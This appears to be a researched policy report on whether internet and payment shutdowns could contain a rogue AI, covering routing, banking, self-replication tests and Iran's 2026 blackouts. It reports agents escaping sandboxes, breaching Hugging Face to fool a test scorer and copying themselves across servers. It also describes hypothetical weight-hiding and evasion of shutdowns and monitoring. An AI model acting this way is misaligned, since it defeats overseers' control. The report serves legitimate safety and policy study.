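# The feasibility and cost of internet and financial shutdowns as emergency responses to rogue AI

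## The levers and the systems they act on

An internet shutdown is a deliberate interruption of network service in a region, a country or, in theory, the whole world. A financial shutdown closes the systems people use to pay each other and trade, or cuts off particular banks and customers from them. Governments have cut the internet during protests and school exams, and have closed banks to stop runs. More recently, researchers and legislators have discussed such measures as a way to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) that has escaped human control.

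Internet and financial shutdowns are proposed for situations in which an AI is running on machines that its developer does not control, perhaps in several countries, and the developer cannot switch it off. Officials could try to cut the network those machines use or freeze the money that pays for them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

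The tool such a committee would use tends to be called a "kill switch" in public debate. The phrase fits the easy case, in which a company runs the model on its own servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that in this case "you literally unplug a cable". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to keep that ability. Vermeer called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". The British government rejected calls for a last-resort power in September 2026, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not cut power to an escaped system both swiftly and lawfully. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who,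 If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want a switch have left unclear who would pull it, what it would shut off and when. What it would shut off is partly an engineering matter that depends on how data and money travel.

### Rogue AI, containment and neutralization

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate both outside human control and in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended. A rogue AI is the system responsible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* requires only one of these conditions, but that would include a misbehaving chatbot that stops as soon as its operator closes the session, which can be handled without cutting a network. The agents that escaped their intended controls and broke into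 the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 fit the narrower definition.

Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading and acting further. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes it as an attack on the infrastructure the AI depends on: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. The AI may survive containment but can no longer operate freely. Neutralization is the later step of removing every working copy. Gruetzemacher insists that it come before anyone restores service, because lifting containment too early would let the AI spread and act again.

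Gruetzemacher gives a hypothetical example in which an AI, before its capture, splits its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) into pieces and hides them on many household devices. A small program on those devices monitors the news, then reassembles and restarts the model when governments are reported to be relaxing their measures. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model this way might be impractically slow. But even without such a scheme, neither cutting the internet nor freezing money deletes copies stored on ordinary disks, and those copies can start again once the connection is restored. Vermeer likewise concludes that every method of shutting down the internet he examines could at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it by other means, without the internet to help them coordinate.

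### The path of a packet

Suppose a copy of a rogue AI on an office computer in Cologne is sending a file to a rented server in Virginia named files.example.com. The computer splits the file into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the server's numerical address. To get that address, the computer first looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many machines.

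*Brief Overview of the Root Server System* (Conrad, 2020) describes how a computer finds the address for a name such as "example.com". The computer sends its question to a resolver, usually one that its internet provider runs. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it answers from its cache, a store of earlier answers. Otherwise it sends the question to one of the 13 root servers, which returns a list of the servers for ".com". One of those returns a list of the servers for "example.com", and a server on that list returns the address. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers. Each root server is a large set of machines, and in 2020 there were more than 1,000 machines in total.

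This is the first place to stop the transfer. The provider can set its resolver to refuse the name, the operator of ".com" can delete the entry for example.com, and the root operators could in principle stop answering altogether. Caches would delay the effect of a root shutdown, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. A more serious limitation is that software doesn't need DNS if it has already stored the numerical address.

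The packets then leave the office through its access provider, the company that sells it a connection. Once someone has identified the customer, the provider can disconnect it without affecting anyone else.

Beyond the provider, the internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network or group of networks that one organization runs under a single routing policy. *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual survey from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 ASes at the start of 2026. About 11,400 of them carried traffic for others, and the rest were at the edge of the network. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) computes the paths between ASes, according to *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (Sriram and Montgomery, 2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST.

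The hosting company in Virginia announces to its neighbors that it can deliver packets for a certain block of addresses. Each neighbor compares this path with any others it has stored for the same block. If the new path is better, the neighbor adopts it and announces it onward with itself as the next step. Eventually the provider in Cologne has a route to Virginia, though no router holds a map of the whole path.

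A route withdrawal travels the same way. APNIC explains that when a router receives one, it searches its stored announcements for another path. If it finds one, it switches to that path and announces it instead. Otherwise, it passes the withdrawal on. So if the hosting company withdraws its own addresses from all its neighbors, the server becomes unreachable from everywhere, but if a network in the middle of the route withdraws, traffic usually takes another path. An operator in the middle can also leave the route in place and discard the packets. Sriram and Montgomery recommend a version of this, remotely triggered black hole filtering, against floods of malicious traffic. It could work equally well against a rogue AI whose address was known.

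In Frankfurt the packets reach DE-CIX, one of the largest internet exchange points (IXPs), which are sites where many networks exchange traffic directly. Its operator could switch off the connections. Vermeer cites a count of more than 1,000 exchanges with at least two connected networks, but a few, including DE-CIX, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. The large content companies also maintain private links that bypass the exchanges, so closing DE-CIX would not necessarily disconnect the networks that meet there from each other.

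Finally, the packets have to cross the Atlantic to reach the server in Virginia. Submarine cables carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents, according to the estimate Vermeer uses, and more than 600 were active or planned as of early 2025. A cable operator can turn off the equipment at the landing station on the shore, or someone can cut the cable, which then needs a repair ship. Traffic would shift to other cables or, if those were also disabled, to satellites, which have far less capacity. If the packets reach Virginia anyway, the hosting company can switch off the server.

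Officials can therefore target a single customer or server only at the two ends of the path, and only after someone has located the AI. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of locating the AI as one of five ways a power cutoff could fail. Officials who don't know where the AI is can act only in the middle of the path, where every measure affects many other users and traffic can take another route.

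### The path of a payment

Suppose the AI has gained use of the Cologne firm's bank account and orders a $20,000 payment to the hosting company for the server in Virginia.

The payment order reaches the firm's bank through the bank's website. The bank checks the login, the balance and the sanctions lists, then deducts the sum. It could stop the payment at this point by freezing the account, which would cut off one customer's access to money. Like the access provider, the bank would have to know whose account to freeze.

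A bank in Cologne probably has no account with the hosting company's bank in Virginia or with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It keeps its dollars with a correspondent bank, which is a larger bank, perhaps in New York, that holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them. The Cologne bank instructs the New York bank through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT holds no money, but it can disconnect the Cologne bank, which blocks SWIFT payment instructions for all of that bank's customers at once. The New York bank can reject the instruction or close the Cologne bank's account.

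If the New York bank accepts, it reduces the Cologne bank's balance in its own books and pays the Virginia bank, typically over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. The Federal Reserve lowers the New York bank's balance and raises the Virginia bank's. This final transfer of money between banks is called settlement, and the sender cannot call it back. The Virginia bank then credits the hosting company. The Federal Reserve could stop the payment by closing Fedwire, which would also stop every other payment waiting there, or the Virginia bank could stop it by freezing the hosting company's account.

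Stopping the message does not stop settlement. If SWIFT disconnects the Cologne bank a minute after the instruction has reached New York, the dollars still move. Banks can also send instructions without SWIFT, using another messaging network or telephone calls with agreed codes. This is slow and prone to mistakes, but the accounts in New York and at the Federal Reserve work as before. Settlement in some other currencies depends more on SWIFT. CHAPS, the British system for large payments, receives instructions over SWIFT's network, so a SWIFT failure would delay settlement in pounds until the banks switched to a fallback.

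When an exchange halts trading, nobody can make new trades there, but trades from the day before still settle, and the Cologne firm's payment still goes through because it doesn't use an exchange. Gruetzemacher points to the US rule that halts share trading when prices fall rapidly as a model for automatic brakes on AI. That may be a good model, but a trading halt itself would directly restrain only an AI that was trading.

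Cutting a country's internet also shuts down its financial system to some degree. Large banks mostly reach SWIFT over private connections, but their customers' orders come in over the public internet. On 7 July 2025, a fire at the Ramses Central building, a telecommunications hub in Cairo, disrupted Egypt's internet service and led to a temporary suspension of trading on the stock exchange, according to APNIC.

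### Four measures for every lever

Speed is the time between a decision and its effect. After a routing change, routers settle on a new state in an average of 20 to 45 seconds for IPv4, the older and larger of the internet's two address systems, and 40 to 50 seconds for IPv6, according to APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026). Much of this delay is deliberate, because routers commonly wait 27 to 30 seconds between announcements to keep the system from oscillating. These averages describe everyday changes. In a mass withdrawal, some routers might receive updates faster than they could process them and keep advertising paths that no longer existed. People are slower than routers. Axios reports that OpenAI's new emergency procedure gives responders 30 minutes to identify an alarm as false before they must pause the activity, and that procedure involves only one company, with no ministers or lawyers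 to consult.

Completeness is the share of the targeted traffic or payments that stops, and leakage is the share that continues. How much leakage matters depends on what the AI needs, so total volume can be a misleading measure. Disabling every submarine cable would stop more than 99 percent of traffic between continents, but the remainder would be more than enough for copies of an AI to send each other short instructions.

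Collateral damage is harm to people and services that were not the target. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military among the things that now rely on the internet. The harm grows the longer the outage lasts. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they expect to be able to manage the damage.

Some levers can be reversed faster than others. An operator can re-announce a withdrawn route within minutes, while a severed cable may take weeks to repair. But a quick reversal is not always safe. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people expect to reset quickly, from escalatory measures against an AI that is working to evade control. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should keep the escalatory measures in place until they have verified that the threat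 is gone. Such a shutdown would have to last until the AI is neutralized, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

No public record up to early December 2026 documents a government using an internet or financial shutdown against a rogue AI. The British government's latest statement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, calls for nations to keep humans in control of AI. Evidence about how these levers perform has to come from analogies with censorship, accidents, sanctions and financial crises. Governments that cut off a population are mostly dealing with people who cannot build their own routes, whereas Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might. During an accidental outage, no adversary is adapting and the engineers are all trying to restore the network. Deliberate shutdowns and accidental outages therefore probably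 both understate leakage, though accidents may overstate the damage because nobody could choose which hospitals and power stations to spare.

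## What an AI acting on its own needs from networks and money

An AI running outside its developer's control needs hardware and electricity, network access both to copy itself and to coordinate and act, and money or stolen access to get computing power. A shutdown takes away one of these. This achieves more if the AI needs that resource all the time than if it needed it only once.

### Continuous and one-time needs

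Hardware and power are the only things an AI needs at all times. A language model calculates each word from its weights, so it stops when the machine running it stops. Most ordinary machines are too weak to run a large model, which needs graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold its weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, used two H100 GPUs for a model with 122 billion parameters and a single, older A100 for models with 27 and 35 billion. According to the study, only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing hardware as the main place to intervene.

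An AI needs to obtain the weights only once. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model normally cannot read its own weights and has to work through an agent program that can open the file containing them. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the AI must reach that file and move it out of the company. Once the file is out, Barnett and colleagues expect that preventing its use would be very hard. Open-weight models don't have this barrier because anyone can download them.

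Each new copy then needs a connection for as long as the transfer takes. Air and colleagues found that after the transfer, a copy with its own weights and software had no external dependencies. Some AI agents, however, need a permanent connection. For example, an agent program on a laptop may send every query to a model in a company's data center. The program is small and easy to copy, but every copy stops working if the company closes the account.

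The connection an AI uses to coordinate and act falls somewhere in between. A copy that loses it can keep computing, but it can't reach victims, suppliers or other copies beyond its local network. Cutting the connection may therefore prevent much harm even though the AI keeps running.

An AI needs a recurring supply of money only if it rents its machines. According to Air and colleagues, a server with two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour and one with a single A100 costs $1 to $2. If the hosting company in Virginia treated the Cologne firm's $20,000 as credit, the payment would keep a two-H100 server running for roughly 100 to 170 days. Freezing the firm's bank account the next morning would change nothing for months unless the hosting company also cancelled the contract. Cutting off money would more easily stop the AI from expanding, because a thousand such servers would cost about $3.6 million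 to $5.8 million a month, which the AI would have to obtain and move through banks or in cryptocurrency.

An AI running on hijacked machines has no such bill. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Their worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, runs open-weight models on the computers it has broken into, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing and there is no account with an AI company to close.

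### The bandwidth arithmetic

An AI needs to send far more data to copy itself than to coordinate. A model whose weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 2.2 hours to copy over a connection of 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, and about 4.6 days at 20 megabits (20 million bits) per second. A text message of 1,000 bytes would take less than a thousandth of a second to transmit at either speed.

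| What the AI sends | 1 gigabit per second | 20 megabits per second | 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message of 1,000 bytes | 0.000008 seconds | 0.0004 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Model of 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 13 hours | 3 years |
| Model of 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days | 25 years |

These times assume that the transfer uses the whole connection and has no overhead, so real transfers would be slower. The model's one-terabyte size is also an assumption. The largest model that has copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that ratio, a one-terabyte model would have about a trillion parameters, eight times as many.

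Drastically slowing a country's international links would thus delay the arrival of a large model by days or years while barely affecting coordination. But only the first copy has to cross the slow link, because the AI can then make further copies over fast connections inside the country. An open-weight model might not need to cross at all, because people in the country may already have downloaded it. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where the model was publicly available, instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this.

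### Replication in tests

In 2024 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Models at the time could not complete every step, and developers were already relaxing their rules on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic had listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

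Researchers first tested the steps separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into obtaining resources, copying out the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there, and tests these with 86 tasks in 20 families. The five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the components. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed the benchmark, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could, so a model that passed might still fail a real company's fraud checks.

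AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though AISI saw no model attempt replication spontaneously. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found the best models strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing themselves on machines and keeping access. That ranking weakens the hope that a lack of money would hold a rogue AI back. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models on replication tasks in a controlled command-line environment. They completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, or 65 percent.

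Air and colleagues combined the steps in May 2026 by instructing an agent to break into a specified server and install a working copy of a model on it. The server ran a web application with one weakness, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19 percent). Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and much smaller, succeeded in 16 of 48 (33 percent). These figures exclude refusals, which were common. The larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

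Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Their developers keep the models' weights private, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copies of themselves. The scores therefore measure how well a strong model can break in and install a model, but not whether it could first steal its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6 percent of its runs. Both developers have since released stronger models.

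In a further experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

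The targets were easy, however. They had none of the defenses companies normally put around a server, and each stored its login details where a real application rarely would. The agent also knew which server to attack, and every server had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs.

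A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy needs more than three suitable targets. At 6 percent, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B at the third step of a chain, it needs about 17. The supply of targets might limit growth, but time would not, since an attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a Mandiant figure that Air and colleagues cite. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* presents the result as a sign of where AI hacking tools are going rather than of an AI breaking loose.

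Guan and colleagues' worm spread further, though over a smaller area. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes its 15 trials, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 devices and copied itself to 20.4, in chains of up to seven generations. It exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended. People built the worm and released it on a deliberately vulnerable network, so it is evidence about capability rather than about an AI escaping.

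The worm's design still matters for shutdowns, because hijacked machines with GPUs could do the reasoning for copies on weaker devices. The worm might therefore survive the loss of the server that launched it, but the weaker devices would need a continuous connection to a stronger one. Dividing the network into closed segments, isolating infected machines and patching them still stop the spread, and a company can do all of this on its own premises.

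### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

No experimenter told the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to attack it. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service and then got onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

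METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The traffic suggests that coordination takes little bandwidth. If 70,000 messages averaged 1,000 bytes, a 20-megabit-per-second connection could carry them all in 28 seconds, though the files would take longer.

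Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and reports no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stolen credentials, copied data and a foothold in a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal, but no transfer of the model's own weights. The agents acted outside their developer's machines but still needed OpenAI's hardware to run their reasoning. When many of their runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

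OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by stopping its own computers, but it took a while to do so. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, during earlier misbehavior by agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another alert came on July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. The next day OpenAI linked the two, blocked the test from running and cut the sandboxes' outbound connections. By July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models and locked away the weights, but on July 29 they found one more version still running.

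If a company needs ten days to find the last running version in its own data centers, officials searching other people's machines would probably need longer. The delay in July came from the time it took to notice the problem and decide to act. Hugging Face and OpenAI could each cut the agents off as soon as they chose to, without anyone shutting down a network or a bank.

The next such group of agents may be harder to remove. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argues as a personal view that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months of the August report. Such an operation might also interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a mundane reason agents might try this: companies train them to pursue a task by whatever means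 they can find, and more computing power helps with almost any task.

### Three cases

The evidence suggests three cases that call for different responses.

In case A, the AI runs only in known data centers. It may do serious damage elsewhere, as in July, but every copy runs in a building whose operator can cut the power or unplug the network. Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions at the data center level as technically ready. But the operator must notice the problem and be willing to act, and its monitoring and controls must work.

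In case B, some copies run on rented or compromised machines. Officials no longer have a complete list of addresses, though each machine still has an owner and a network provider who could disconnect it. A copy keeps running only if someone pays the rent or, on a compromised machine, the owner doesn't notice it. The AI also needs working connections to replace the copies it loses. The chain from Canada to India was a small example of case B, which the researchers set up on machines they had rented. The July breach came close, since the agents had footholds on other companies' machines, but the model never ran on them, so the breach remained in case A.

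Case C is the one that would make a global shutdown tempting. Copies run all over the world, each with its own weights, suitable hardware and enough instructions to operate without contacting other copies or a central server. Cutting the network would stop these copies from spreading and from acting remotely, but they would keep running. Tests have shown that a single copy can be self-sufficient, but they have not shown anything close to worldwide spread, which would require a very large number of vulnerable machines with GPUs.

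That supply is growing, because capable models are getting smaller and more people own the hardware to run them. Air and colleagues note that both of the smaller models that succeeded in their tests can run on consumer GPUs. According to Barnett and colleagues, controls on consumer hardware lack even working prototypes.

Which case applies doesn't depend on the number of machines. Ten thousand agent programs on laptops around the world belong in case A if they all call one company's model, because the company can stop them by switching the model off. Ten copies of an agent on three continents, each with its own weights and a GPU, are closer to case C.

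## How governments cut countries off, and what still gets through

Officials who cannot find every copy of an AI on their territory could try to isolate the whole territory. Governments have often cut their own populations off from the internet, and companies that measure internet traffic have recorded these shutdowns, sometimes minute by minute. The best-documented case is Iran, which was almost entirely offline for more than 100 of the first 146 days of 2026.

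### Ways to disconnect a country

The crudest method is to withdraw routes. The government orders providers to stop announcing their addresses, each provider's engineers change the settings on its border routers, and within a minute or so networks abroad have no path to those addresses. Egypt's providers did this on the night of 27 January 2011, withdrawing about 3,500 routes. The large ones dropped out one after another over about 15 minutes, which suggests that officials contacted them separately. Noor, a smaller provider, stayed online until 31 January. Service returned on 2 February.

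Iran relied mainly on the same method in November 2019, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). IODA, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that monitors outages, recorded Iranian providers going offline at different times and by different means in 2019. The drawback for a government is that withdrawing a route cuts off everyone behind it, including any ministry, bank or state broadcaster on the same network.

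In June 2025, during the twelve-day war with Israel, Iran left its routes in place and blocked the traffic itself. Networks abroad still had a valid path to Iranian addresses and kept sending packets, but equipment at the national gateway discarded most of them. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, describe three techniques used together: false answers to DNS lookups, a list of permitted protocols, and deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets as well as their addresses. They put the fall in international traffic at about 90 percent, while *IRAN* (2026), by Filterwatch, a project that documents Iranian censorship, puts it at up to 97 percent. Filterwatch and its partners called the event a "stealth blackout" because the routing tables looked normal throughout. This method takes more equipment than withdrawing routes, but it lets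 a government make exceptions.

Providers can also cut off their own customers. On 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election, Uganda's communications regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, saw almost no traffic from Uganda for the next four days. Domestic traffic at the country's internet exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). The order therefore also stopped Ugandans from reaching servers inside Uganda, which a block at the border would not have done.

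Iran had used a part-time version of this in autumn 2022. For 13 days from 21 September, its three largest mobile operators cut their data service from 4 p.m. until around midnight, about 100 hours in total. Fixed lines kept working, which reduced the damage to businesses. Filterwatch found that some traffic moved to those lines during the cuts, and that mobile traffic rose above its usual level each time service came back. A program could also change networks or wait until midnight.

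Some governments routinely shut down the internet. In *Natural disasters and government interference*, Ohlsen (2026) counted ten shutdowns in Sudan between 13 and 23 April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours, to stop students cheating in national exams. Iraq had three in June, each lasting about 90 minutes. Operators in these countries can evidently switch the internet off and on to a schedule.

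In mid-September 2025 the Taliban began switching off Afghanistan's fiber-optic service province by province, saying they wanted to prevent immorality, and on 29 September they cut it nationwide. Phone calls and mobile data failed too, because mobile masts send their traffic over the same fiber. Service returned after about 48 hours. Switching off the fiber blocks all its traffic instead of filtering it, so satellite links are the only way to make exceptions.

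### The shutdown of 8 January 2026

Protests over prices and the falling currency began in Iran on 28 December 2025. For the next ten days, the authorities interfered with the internet district by district. Phones in parts of Tehran showed a connection, but apps did not load and virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, carried no data.

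Iran's state Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which carries the vast majority of the country's international traffic, began to withdraw its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC on 8 January. By 11:50, the IPv6 address space announced by Iranian networks had shrunk by 98.5 percent, according to Cloudflare data reported in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026).

How much this mattered depends on how one counts traffic. Before the withdrawal, IPv6 made up around 12 percent of the traffic from Iran that Cloudflare attributes to humans. But Doug Madory (2026), who heads internet analysis at Kentik, a company that collects traffic summaries from network operators' routers, puts IPv6 at less than 1 percent of traffic into Iran in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, and thinks the average Iranian was unlikely to notice. Kentik's figure is a share of all bits, while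 Cloudflare's is a share of non-automated requests to the sites it serves. Both could be right if the devices on IPv6 were mostly phones making many small requests, while video and other large downloads came over IPv4. For an AI, the share of requests would better indicate how much coordination a cut prevents, and the share of bits how much copying of weights it prevents.

The reason TIC began with IPv6 is uncertain. Filterwatch (2026) argues that Iran's inspection equipment works better on IPv4, so the authorities pushed traffic onto the older system before closing it. This explanation fits the order of events but is an inference. Cloudflare treats the IPv6 withdrawal as a possible early sign of the shutdown, but probably not a direct cause.

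The main cut began at 16:30 UTC, 8 p.m. in Tehran. Traffic fell by nearly 90 percent within half an hour and had almost stopped by 18:45. At 19:00 TIC also disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, and from every network it exchanged traffic with for free. IODA could still see about 98 percent of Iran's IPv4 address space in the world's routing tables, but hardly any device at those addresses answered its probes. The routes were intact, but something at the edge of the network was discarding the packets.

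The main cut took two and a quarter hours, in a country where the state controls the gateway and had rehearsed the method seven months earlier. Egypt's cruder method had taken about fifteen minutes. The withdrawal of IPv6 gave almost five hours' warning to anyone watching the public routing tables. In the Palisade experiment, a model copied itself onto servers in three more countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. An AI that recognized the warning might have had time to copy itself abroad before the country was cut off.

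This shutdown went further than earlier ones. In 2025 Iranians could still use the National Information Network (NIN), a domestic network of approved sites and services. In January the authorities took down the NIN as well, along with text messages, many landlines and even the unrestricted SIM cards that officials carry. According to IODA, Project Ainita, which tracks Iranian censorship, thought the operation looked rushed because it disabled the government's own exceptions. The domestic cut was probably not complete, however. Filterwatch says a messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure kept hundreds of thousands of people in touch during the blackout, so parts of the network must have stayed up or come back early.

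### The partial return and the second shutdown

The authorities then reopened the network in stages. Several universities were online for a few hours on 9 January, though Belson could not tell whether this was deliberate. Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, and domestic banking and ride-hailing services on 17 January. Google Search came back the next day, while nearly all other foreign services remained unreachable. Traffic returned and dropped several times before a more lasting recovery on 27 January.

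When the internet came back, it was whitelisted, meaning that the gateway blocked everything except approved users and services. Ordinary censorship blocks only a list of forbidden sites. The approved services included Google, Bing, Gmail, Outlook, the app stores, ChatGPT, the code-sharing site GitHub and PlayStation, according to a Filterwatch list cited by Aceto and colleagues. By 12 February traffic had reached 59 percent of its level before the shutdown.

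On 28 February the United States and Israel began airstrikes, and within hours Iran blocked international internet traffic again. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC and some of the remainder at 11:47. IPv4 routes again stayed visible. Less than 1 percent of normal traffic continued, and the authorities worked to reduce even that. One drop, on 15 March, coincided with a reported crackdown on approved users who were sharing their access. On 12 March, service had returned for 40 minutes while TIC's fixed-line network was having routing trouble. Madory suspects that the fault briefly removed the block. Forty minutes is long enough to send 300 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

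This shutdown lasted 88 days, or 2,093 hours by the count of the monitoring group NetBlocks (Washington Examiner, *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout*, 2026). Traffic had already crept up in May because authorities approved more foreign sites and more people got "Internet Pro", a paid service with fewer restrictions. On 25 May a new government committee voted nine to two to restore access. The first fixed-line networks reappeared around noon UTC the next day, and mobile operators followed about four hours later. Cloudflare (2026) traced 91.6 percent of the returning web requests to Tehran.

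NetBlocks put Iran's connectivity that week at 86 percent of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 40 percent. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) explains that the first figure describes how many devices could connect and the second how much data they moved. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) attributes the gap to deliberate throttling. The gateway was open, but artificial delays, unstable connections and limits on UDP, a protocol that many VPNs and video calls use, kept the amount of data per device at a record low. The traffic figure is more relevant to someone trying to watch a lecture, but the connectivity figure matters more for a program that only exchanges short messages.

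Traffic later climbed as high as 90 percent of its level before the shutdown, then settled at about 59 percent, close to its February level, according to Ohlsen. In August, users in several cities again reported speeds so low that they could not open Google. Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) reports that one of them complained that only Internet Pro customers could still connect, at ten times the price. By October the government had turned to satellite connections. Most devices in the country can connect to the internet, but the state grants or sells good connections to the rest of the world.

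Restoring service has tended to take longer than cutting it. Isik Mater of NetBlocks, quoted in the Miami Herald, said access sometimes took weeks to reach some areas after earlier Iranian blackouts. In May, the head of TIC asked for patience, saying recovery would take several days because the disruption had lasted so long.

### One gateway and a domestic network

Iran could do all this because for decades only two organizations have connected the country to the outside internet. They are TIC and IPM, a research institute that set up Iran's first internet link in the 1990s and now mainly serves universities. The state also controls all the major telecom operators, directly or indirectly. The Supreme National Security Council sent its order for the January shutdown to TIC, according to Filterwatch, and that one company could then stop nearly all traffic.

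The other condition was the NIN, which Iran began building around 2012. That year, Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it using servers inside the country and found Iranian networks routing traffic to one another's private addresses, the kind a home router gives laptops and phones. Devices with these addresses can reach each other within Iran, but nobody on the public internet can open a connection to them. The government spent years moving shops, banks and messaging onto this network so that cutting off the outside internet would do less damage. By mid-January, the damage was still great enough to push the authorities into reopening parts of the network.

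The United States has no equivalent of TIC. The number of gateways in a country depends on how one defines a gateway, but the difference in scale is clear. In 2012 the American monitoring firm Renesys counted the companies in each country that had direct connections to foreign networks. It considered the 61 countries with only one or two such companies to be at severe risk of disconnection, and the 32 with more than 40, including the United States and the Netherlands, to be extremely resistant. The counts are old, but the distinction still holds. To copy the Iranian method, an American official would have to install filters at dozens of competing companies, many with several crossing points each, on two coasts and two land borders.

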